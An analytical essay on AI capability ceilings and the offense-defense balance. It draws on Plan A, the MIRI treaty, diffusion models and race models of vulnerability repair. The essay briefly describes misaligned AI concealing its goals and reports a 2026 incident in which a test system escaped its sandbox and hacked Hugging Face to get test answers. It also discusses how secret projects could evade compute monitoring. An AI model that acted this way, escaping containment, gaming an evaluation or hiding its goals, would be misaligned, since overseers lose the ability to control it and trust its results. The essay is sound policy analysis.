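# Attack and defense when all AI is held at human level

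## What a human-level ceiling would forbid, and why defense is at issue

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Some researchers expect companies to build AI far more capable than any person before this research succeeds, and they propose holding AI at a fixed level in the meantime. A capability ceiling is a rule that no AI system may exceed a set level of ability, in this case roughly that of top human experts. The plateau is the period during which the rule holds.

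The case for waiting rests largely on failures that stay hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this case in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, possibly while hiding this. If it is very capable, it may notice that its goals are wrong and conceal this until it no longer has to. Developers usually let a failure happen and then repair it, but they cannot do so here because a system stronger than they are may not allow the repair.

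A human-level ceiling would forbid superhuman systems, meaning systems that do a task better than any human expert, either in one field (narrow) or across most fields (general). Some of those systems would protect people, perhaps by spotting outbreaks earlier, securing software more thoroughly or catching a misaligned AI that human inspectors would miss. Few authors have asked directly whether forbidding them would give attackers a lasting advantage, so much of the answer has to be inferred from related evidence.

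### Where three proposals draw the line

The proposal closest to a human-level ceiling is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. Axios reported on it on 9 July (*First look*, 2026). *Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and let each other check that they are doing so, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in general) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

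The two governments first raise a joint ceiling step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at what the plan calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which Kokotajlo describes as AI that is as good as a top human expert at basically every profession, but not substantially better. The ceiling limits only the AIs' quality, so companies keep making copies, which may think a hundred times faster than people. The AI population can double once or twice a year until governments use tradable limits on chips and robots to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of the interview that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

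A much lower ceiling would leave the plan without the AI workforce it needs for alignment research, and a higher one would leave it unable to contain the AIs. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest human-level AIs, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that heavily guarded data centers, with AIs from rival companies and countries watching one another, could contain systems at the level of top human geniuses but not a superintelligence.

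Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would instead forbid systems that combine high autonomy (acting without close supervision), high generality (working across many subjects) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems that are not high in all three, which he calls Tool AI, would stay legal and could be extremely capable. A program that only predicts protein structures, but does so better than any biologist, would presumably be allowed. Aguirre would also cap the computing power available for running AI as well as for training it, partly to keep systems from operating too quickly, whereas Plan A relies on their speed.

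The lowest of the three lines comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would halt capability growth before anyone builds a general system that could automate AI research. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so it would regulate the computation used in training, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Existing models could stay in use, and narrow applications such as self-driving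 cars would be exempt.

Limiting computation limits ability only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (3^5 × 10^24). That is more than the 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP that Aguirre gives for the leading models of early 2025. This is why the treaty also restricts research on algorithms.

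### What "human-level" leaves open

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ enormously at any kind of cognitive work. A typical professional, a good expert and the best expert alive would set three different ceilings, and nobody reaches the highest one in every subject. Aguirre points out that a system at top-expert level across essentially all cognitive tasks has the kind of ability that a large collection of experts would have if one could combine them.

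One copy working at human speed adds one expert to the world, while a million copies at a hundred times human speed do a hundred million expert-years of work in a calendar year. Both cases are human-level by any test of a single copy. Which of these the rule permits may matter more to a defender than the exact skill of each copy, and the proposals differ on this, as Aguirre's cap on running systems shows.

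Real systems are also better in some fields than in others, so a human-level ceiling could mean two things. A strict ceiling would forbid a system from exceeding the best human expert in any field. A looser one would let development continue until the system matched the best experts even in its weakest field, by which time it might far exceed them in others. Plan A's language permits either reading. "Exactly as good" suggests the strict rule, while "dominating" suggests a system at least as good as the experts everywhere and better in places. (Drawing the distinction this way is an inference from Aguirre's remarks on uneven ability.) Under the looser rule, defenders might have superhuman help with software but only expert-level help with virology, and so might attackers.

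The strict rule would also forbid some existing systems, because AI already outperforms human experts in some areas. Narrow programs have long beaten every human at chess and Go. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Aguirre puts the human experts' average at 70 percent and the score of OpenAI's o3 at 88 percent, and stronger models have since replaced o3. Exam results are weak evidence about research ability. An incident from July 2026 is more telling. An OpenAI system under test used previously unknown software flaws to escape its sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of the test's answers. Kokotajlo says Hugging Face recognized that an AI was at work partly from the speed of the attack. The incident shows expert-grade work at a pace people do not reach, though it doesn't prove that any single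 step was beyond a top human hacker.

In some fields, a regulator who enforced the strict rule in 2026 would have to withdraw or weaken systems already in use. Scher and colleagues avoid this by leaving existing models alone, and Plan A does so by letting its ceiling rise for several years before the halt.

For the question of defense, the useful definition of human-level AI is a system whose single copy matches top human experts at work that takes only thinking and a computer. This fixes the quality of the work, but the system may still be faster and cheaper than the experts and run in many copies.

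### Attackers, defenders and what each must spend

There are four kinds of attacker. States have intelligence services, money and large data centers of their own. Criminals mostly want profit. Lone actors, especially terrorists, have few resources but may aim at mass death, which criminals and most states do not. Misaligned AI, unlike the others, can start inside the systems its target relies on. Of the five large problems Kokotajlo sees on the road to superintelligence, he ranks loss of control to AI first and misuse by terrorists, small rogue states and criminals last.

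The three defensive tasks at issue are detecting and containing outbreaks, finding and repairing flaws in software, and detecting misaligned AI. A strict ceiling would deny defenders any system that does one of these jobs better than the best people can. For example, it would ban an outbreak detector that could recognize an engineered pathogen in data that puzzled every virologist, and a program that could detect deception from a model's internal workings more reliably than any researcher. Defenders would still have human-level AI, possibly in enormous numbers.

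How much that loss matters depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains by spending a given amount. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) traces the concept to military strategy and the study of international relations. Suppose a vandal's can of paint costs $5 and cleaning the wall costs the shop owner $100. The owner spends $20 for every dollar the vandal spends. If the owner then pays once for a coating that lets paint wash off, and each cleaning costs $2, the vandal spends more than the owner from then on, although neither has become any cleverer.

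AI changes the balance by lowering some of these costs. If it lowered both sides' costs by the same factor, the ratio would not change. The ratio shifts when one side's costs are mostly for thinking, which human-level AI makes cheap, and the other's are mostly for materials, physical labor and waiting for people to act. This is an inference from the definition, and it means that giving both sides equal AI need not make the contest equal.

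Corsi and colleagues regard AI technology as largely neutral, and they accept that the same system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. But they argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than comprehensive defense, which needs many parties to work together and keep adapting. Their argument is conceptual, so they do not estimate how large the attacker's advantage is.

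### Two opposing arguments

One argument holds that defense needs superior AI and that a ceiling takes it away. It runs as follows.

1. With equal AI on both sides, attack costs less than defense in at least some fields where a single success can be catastrophic.
2. In those fields, defenders can hold out only if their AI is better than the attackers' or reaches them well before it reaches attackers.
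3. A ceiling stops the best systems, which are mostly in defenders' hands, while weaker ones go on improving until attackers have human-level AI too.
4. Extra copies, speed and money cannot make up for the missing superiority.
5. Regulators cannot exempt superhuman defensive systems without defeating the purpose of the ceiling.

It follows that the ceiling locks in an advantage for attackers, for as long as the plateau lasts.

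Scher and colleagues come closest to stating premises 1 and 2. They consider it likely that AI will bring technologies with which attacking takes few resources and defending is infeasible, and name biological weapons as a possible example. For critical computer systems, they expect a dangerous period in which AI can already carry out attacks but has not yet hardened all the targets. They conclude, however, that the world should stop AI early rather than rely on defense to keep up. They do not take the further step of turning this worry into an objection to a human-level ceiling.

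That step works only in some fields. Suppose that without a ceiling, defenders' AI would be better than attackers' by some margin, and that a ceiling eventually removes the margin. Where defenders can hold at equal skill, losing the margin does no harm. Where they would fail even with the full margin, losing it also does no harm, and the ceiling may help by limiting the attacker. The ceiling does damage in fields where defenders would hold with better AI but fail with equal AI. Biology may not be one of those fields. Kokotajlo fears that one terrorist with a good enough pathogen could be hard or even impossible to stop, even if the defenders had better AI, more of it and more money. If he is right, superhuman defense would not solve the problem, and the most frightening example offered for the first argument does not support it.

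The opposing argument starts from the attackers' side of the ceiling.

6. The ceiling binds attackers as well, so nobody has to withstand a superhuman attack.
7. Defenders have more money and more computing power, and they have access that attackers lack, for instance to their own source code and to the insides of their own models.
8. Most defensive failures come from protections that nobody has installed, built or paid for, and few from a shortage of intelligence.
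9. Governments and companies will use the plateau to put those protections in place.

If these hold, human-level defense that people deploy widely and early keeps pace with human-level attack.

Kokotajlo accepts a good part of this. He is mostly unworried about weak attackers because "good guys with AIs" can beat bad ones if they have more funding and better AIs. Plan A deliberately weakens the advantage in AI quality, since it is meant to let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Defenders would still have more funding. The plan also keeps some control over access by leaving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) unpublished and having the models refuse dangerous requests. Beyond that, it relies on a large effort to harden the world against attack. Kokotajlo calls his answer on terrorism even less satisfying than his answers to the other problems.

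The second argument also draws support from *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study treats as open whether AI cyber tools will give attack or defense the net advantage, and holds that decisions about research and deployment can shape the outcome. That is a reason to take premises 8 and 9 seriously, but it is hardly evidence that anybody will make the right decisions. A passage in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* recommends defenses that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves", meaning protection spread among all potential victims instead of a central power that watches everyone. A commenter replies that societies rarely build such defenses in advance, and that even Covid-19 brought no massive investment in fast preemptive ones.

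Each premise can fail on its own, and different evidence bears on each. Premise 3 depends on how quickly attackers reach the ceiling once the leaders have stopped, because that determines the defender's lead (how long defenders have a capability before attackers do). The choice between premise 4 and premise 7's reliance on greater resources depends on what large numbers of equally skilled copies can accomplish. In software, one can test premises 1 and 8 together by comparing how cheaply AI finds flaws with how slowly owners install repairs. In biology, one can test the same two premises against slower processes, such as making vaccines and refitting buildings. The search for misaligned AI is a hard test of premise 2, because the inspector and the suspect may be equally able and differ only in the inspector's access. Premise 5 depends on whether superhuman defenses can be separated from superhuman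 weapons.

Premises 6 and 9 depend on time. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate at least 98.5 percent of AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway capability growth. But chips and algorithms improve every year, so breaking the ceiling in secret gets easier as the plateau goes on. He also expects a longer delay to reduce the danger from AI while other dangers, such as bioengineered pandemics, keep growing. A long plateau gives defenders more time to install protections, but it also gives attackers more time to try.

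## How a ceiling shrinks the defender's lead

Once the leading companies stop at the ceiling, the defender's lead lasts only until attackers reach it too. How long that takes depends on what put the leaders ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the lead mostly to spending. Whoever spends the most on training gets the best model, but the same amount of money buys everyone a better model each year.

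### Why leaders normally stay ahead

In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computation for training. The state of hardware determines how many operations b those dollars buy, so b = f_h(i). The state of algorithms determines the performance p that those operations yield, so p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something one can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as solving coding problems, arise from performance less predictably and sometimes appear abruptly.

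Both functions improve over time. If a developer spends the same i next year as this year, better hardware will provide more operations for the money and better algorithms will get more out of each operation, so p will rise. This is the performance effect, the rise over time in the AI performance that a given budget buys. A smaller budget will also be enough next year to reach this year's performance, assuming that extra computation never makes a model worse. This is the access effect, the fall over time in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which lets more actors reach it. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

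They then follow three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has something better, because the same improvements let its own budget buy more.

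A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates how regular this is. Assume that operations per dollar double every two years, as they have for machine-learning chips, and that algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. The cost of a given ability then falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs about 3.2 years to reach the leader's current level (4.2^3.2 is roughly 100). The leader advances by the same factor in that time, so the follower stays about 3.2 years behind for as long as both keep advancing.

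Leaders have done better than that. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment in computation rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, and that these companies increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves.

### What a ceiling changes

Once a developer reaches the ceiling, the performance effect stops for that developer, but the access effect continues. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then a richer developer has been able to gain almost nothing by spending more. Reaching the ceiling keeps getting cheaper for followers until they match the leader. In the example above, the follower reaches it after 3.2 years, and the lead is zero from then on.

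Pilz and colleagues propose that large investors use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Near a ceiling, those investors may have little or no performance advantage to use. Whether defense is feasible then depends on whether the capability itself favors attack. Pilz and colleagues suspect that some capabilities do, especially in biotechnology, and note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Large investors would still have the separate advantage of being able to run more copies than their opponents.

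Applying this to a legal ceiling on capability is an inference, because the paper discusses only technical and practical ceilings. A model reaches a technical ceiling when the training data contain no more information for it to extract. It reaches a practical ceiling when it could still improve but nobody would notice, as with a voice-controlled device that only has to recognize a fixed set of commands. There is nothing to gain by going past either of these, but there is a great deal to gain by exceeding a legal ceiling. Some actors will therefore want to break it, which makes a legal ceiling worse for defenders than the model implies. However, a government that can stop the performance effect by law can also restrict chips, algorithmic research or the publication of models, which would slow the access effect in a way that no natural ceiling does.

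The ceiling also changes how useful a lead is. While AI keeps improving, each new dangerous capability comes with a warning period, so defenders who waste one get another, though the next danger is worse. The last new capability before the ceiling brings the last warning, and after that attackers get nothing new either. Defenders who use this last lead to build protections that stay in place lose little when it runs out, while those relying on permanently better AI lose that advantage entirely.

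### How soon followers could arrive

The best-measured followers are the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that since January the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked at cyber skills alone and put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The gap for models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months.

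The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. The longer one comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model almost seven months older. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

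If the leading companies had stopped improving their AI in mid-2026, and the followers had kept up their pace and continued to publish their models, anyone with suitable hardware would have had an AI equal to the leaders' by the end of that year or early in 2027. A plateau would last for years, so there would be no lead for nearly all of it.

Newer figures do not change this much. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months using tasks timed on professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The groups use different tests, so their figures cannot show whether the cyber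 gap widened again after July, but none of the estimates is close to two years.

A model that is only months behind can be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used 41 known flaws in Chrome and measured how far each model got toward a working exploit. The leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts.

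That was a hard test, and the gap is smaller on others. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had several break into simulated corporate networks. A restricted-access OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report from November 2026. In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker may not need the best model if the same money buys ten attempts with a cheaper one.

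The lags above all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower covers the remaining distance as fast as the leader did, and the leaders may have just sped up. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

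Open models may also be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares these benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's general figure of four months, the gap would be closer to eight. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance. Even a sixteen-month gap would be a small part of a plateau.

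### Whether followers would slow down too

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that followers would keep their pace after the leaders stopped. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo holds that Chinese progress largely relies on American progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI down within one country, his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months but expects China to take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would cut off the supply of both.

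The spending figures fit this. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the 4.2-fold yearly gain assumed earlier, a follower with a tenth of the money should be about 19 months behind. But the GLM models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The comparison is crude because it mixes training with other spending, but it suggests that much of the followers' progress comes from something other than their own spending.

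Copying may not be the whole explanation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and notes that the first GLM model dates from March 2021. Z.ai would still have that skill after an American halt.

Distillation would still partly work under a ceiling. A company that has stopped improving its best model still sells access to it, so a follower can keep learning from that model until it catches up. The follower would lose the help it needs to go further. A tentative inference is that dependence on copying does more to keep followers from passing the ceiling than to preserve the defender's lead below it.

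Copying may leave a longer lead in the most dangerous skills. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) takes as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 Chrome cases. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A plausible mechanism is that the American companies' public models refuse requests for such attacks, so a developer who trains on their answers gets few examples of the most harmful skills. If so, good safeguards on the leaders' models slow down followers as well as ordinary misusers.

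The other doubtful assumption is that followers would be free to publish. A government willing to impose a ceiling might well forbid the release of any model near it, and it would have strong reasons to. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be, with only vetted researchers able to download the riskier models, because a released model can never be recalled and users can strip out its safeguards. They accept that some models may become too dangerous for any degree of open release.

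A ban like that would do little against a state that trains its own models, where the relevant figure is closer to the AI Futures Project's year. It would matter more against a criminal group or a lone terrorist, who would have to steal a model, trick a hosted one into helping, or train their own. In the earlier illustration, an attacker with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget needs more than six years to train its way to the ceiling. An attacker who steals a model doesn't need a training budget, however. AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against foreign states, so a state could have the leaders' model almost as soon as the leaders do. The group concludes from this that a country that slowed its AI development while rushing to improve security could end up with a larger lead over China at superhuman levels than it would get by racing. The same reasoning would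 apply at the ceiling, where a six-month lead that nobody can steal is worth more than a nominal one-year lead that theft could quickly end.

### Plan A lets others catch up on purpose

Most proposals would remove the lead as a side effect, but Plan A aims to remove it, at least with respect to other companies and countries. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control the only armies of AI geniuses. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, he lists four principles for the plan. The third is to spread AI broadly and let others reach the frontier, which he expects to follow from the first two, slowing down and making all AI research public. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, companies in several countries sell equivalent products at the ceiling, and no single company can manipulate elections. The products are sold under rules that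 he compares to the ingredient labels on food.

Shrinking the lead is a serious gain, because an AI company or government far ahead of everyone else could also use its lead to attack. A defender in a small country also has little reason to welcome a lead that someone else holds. When OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, the company defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

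Public research shrinks the defender's lead by strengthening the access effect. If every training method is public, a hostile group needs only chips, data and some competent engineers to train its own model. Plan A would keep model weights secret, so the group would still need all three, but the plan would give up the protection that Pilz and colleagues saw in leaders keeping their algorithms secret.

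A ceiling also shrinks the defender's lead by increasing the number of companies from which a model can leak. Suppose each company at the ceiling has a 2 percent chance per year of having its model weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is then about 6 percent with three companies and about 33 percent with twenty. The 2 percent figure is invented, but more companies would very likely mean a higher chance of theft, and newcomers with weaker security might raise it further.

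Plan A is meant to let rival companies catch up, but not terrorists. It is uncertain whether a government could allow one and prevent the other for years. The plan gives up some protection against many weak attackers to gain protection against a few very strong ones. Kokotajlo ranks terrorists and criminals near the bottom of his list of dangers, which explains why he would accept this tradeoff. Someone who feared engineered pandemics most would like it less. Special rules could give vetted defenders a lead again without giving anyone a monopoly, though they bring problems of their own.

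### When only some obey

The discussion so far assumes that everyone stops at the ceiling. If a secret project passed it, that project would have superhuman AI and lawful defenders would not, however rich they were. Stealing the weights of a model at the ceiling would get the project there sooner, because it could start from that level. The argument that nobody has to withstand a superhuman attack would then fail, and the potential attacker would be one that had already ignored the rules.

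A ceiling in only one country would shrink the defender's lead almost at once. AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown could gain about a year at most and suggests that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Even if many countries took part, Pilz and colleagues expect the access effect to put dangerous models within reach of more and more actors during a long pause. They think global coordination and strict oversight of computation might be needed, and that even these may not give full control.

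Supporters of Plan A reply that secret projects running on smuggled chips would be too small and slow to keep pace with open ones, since nearly all AI chips sit in large data centers that inspectors could find. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first inspection hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and fitting it to each new data center would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price.

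The last point is weaker during a plateau. A secret project has to keep pace with the lawful projects only while they are advancing. Once they have stopped, it only has to pass a fixed ceiling, and it can take its time. If it has a hundredth of everyone else's computation and gets no new chips, but algorithms improve threefold a year, it could do in about four years what all the others together could have done at the start. If restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, that would take over eleven years. Merely passing the ceiling would take less time in both cases, because a single training run never uses all the world's chips. This rough calculation suggests that the reply depends on slow progress in algorithms as well as on counting chips. Plan A would use regulation to slow that progress, but it would also publish whatever progress does occur, so any secret project could use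 it.

Inspection also has to work when governments try to evade it. AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by whistleblowers and penalties, would be enough to enforce a domestic rule. For an agreement between states, it wants physical monitoring devices, because a state can tamper with hardware in its own data centers in ways a company probably would not. The group also worries about "dark compute", unmonitored chips outside the agreement, and recommends limiting it before any deal exists.

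Even perfect monitoring of large data centers would miss some ways of exceeding the ceiling, because a narrow system may need very little computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. The MIRI treaty would begin monitoring at a level a hundred times higher than AlphaFold's. Pilz and colleagues also name host-pathogen prediction as a field where a small specialized model could help someone make a weapon. A small superhuman system for biology could therefore be built in a laboratory that data center inspectors would have no reason to visit.

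A model can also do more when it runs for longer. According to The Decoder's account of the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on security tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). With ten million tokens, it did as well on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. A regulator who certified a model as human-level on the smaller budget would therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a larger one, even if nobody trained a new model or moved any chips.

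Finally, inspectors who find a secret project still have to get someone to shut it down. If the project belongs to a state with nuclear weapons, the lawful side may have no better option than to lift its own ceiling, and its defenders would then start out behind the secret project.

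## What larger numbers can do when skill is capped

Once attackers' AI has also reached the human-level cap, neither side has the better model, but either can still run more copies and run them faster. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides of a conflict increase their investments together, the growth often helps the attacker up to some point and the defender after it. They were writing about armies and software tools, but copies of a human-level AI are a similar kind of investment, because each copy adds effort without adding skill.

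### Why growth can favor attack first and defense later

Older definitions treat the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the attacker should need $6 million to beat one who spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the ratio with a function, E[S] = F(A, D), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's investments and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Under this function, doubling both investments can change the outcome. For example, a wall along half a border does little because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

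Their software case concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. A program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. Each side finds a random selection, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The attacker can then expect to hold

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort, that comes to 1.6 zero-days when each side spends two units, 2.5 at five units, 1.6 at eight and none at ten. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps most of what it finds. When both search a lot, the defender has found nearly everything. A defender who always spends twice as much as the attacker lowers the peak to 1.25.

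Ground invasions follow the same pattern. The attacker can mass its troops at a few points while the defender has to guard the whole front, but defending troops have a local advantage, and only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the front has ten points, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and each side can use at most one unit there. When each army has two units, 1.2 attacking units get through. When each has five, none do, because the defender can place half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring at most double that.

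Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops nearly all attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered too thinly.
- The attack fails overall if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at any.

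Missile defense probably never reaches full coverage. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, about 20 percent of missiles get through, whether each side fires ten or a thousand. To stop them all, a ship would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a large enough defensive swarm might fill the airspace around a target, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens for later work.

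Adding more human-level AI to both sides therefore doesn't generally favor either one. It helps defenders only where full coverage is possible and they have enough copies to get past the peak. The software model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and many people have to install it.

### A race to repair one flaw

The following model adds that delay. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An attacker and a defender search for the same flaw. The attacker finds it at an average rate of a per month and the defender at d per month, and neither search gets easier or harder as time passes. The repair takes effect δ months after the defender finds the flaw. The defender finds it first with probability d/(a+d). The attacker must then fail to find it during the delay, which has probability e^(−aδ). The chance that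 the repair comes first is therefore

d/(a+d) × e^(−aδ).

With a = 0.5, d = 1 and a delay of one month, this chance is 0.67 × 0.61, or about 0.40. If both sides run four times as many copies and search four times as fast, it falls to 0.09. The defender still finds the flaw first two times out of three, but the attacker is much more likely to find it during the following month. The chance returns to 0.40 only if the delay also falls fourfold, to about a week.

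Adding copies only on the defender's side has a limited benefit. A defender with unlimited copies would find the flaw at once but would still have only a 0.61 chance of success, because the attacker would still have a month to find it.

An early start does much more. If the defender begins h months before the attacker, and h is at least as long as the delay, the chance becomes

1 − [a/(a+d)] × e^(−d(h−δ)).

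The defender now fails only if it misses the flaw for the first h − δ months and then loses an even race. With a four-month head start, the repair comes first with probability 0.98.

| Situation | Chance that the repair comes first |
|---|---|
| Both start together (a = 0.5, d = 1, δ = 1) | 0.40 |
| Both run four times as many copies | 0.09 |
| Both run four times as many copies and the delay falls to a quarter | 0.40 |
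| Only the defender runs four times as many copies | 0.54 |
| The defender starts four months earlier | 0.98 |

More copies help the attacker when both sides start together and installation is slow, but they help the defender when its head start is longer than the installation delay. If the defender has a four-month head start, quadrupling both sides' copies cuts its chance of failure from 1.7 percent to about two in a million.

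Published models support the point about delay. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a similar race in which the defender neutralizes a flaw on finding it. The odds depend only on the ratio between the two search rates, so multiplying both rates by the same factor would not change them. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models the race between writing repairs and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). According to CSET's one-page summary, if AI wrote both instantly but owners still took as long to install the repairs, 30 percent more computers would be exposed after a hundred days than today.

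The fall from 0.40 to 0.09 overstates the attacker's gain. With more copies, the defender also finds the flaw sooner, so the attacker has less time to use it. Averaged over all outcomes, the flaw is open to the attacker for 0.81 months with the original numbers and 0.80 months with four times as many copies. The extra copies help an attacker who needs an hour, but they reduce the chance that the flaw stays open for more than two months from 12 percent to 0.6 percent.

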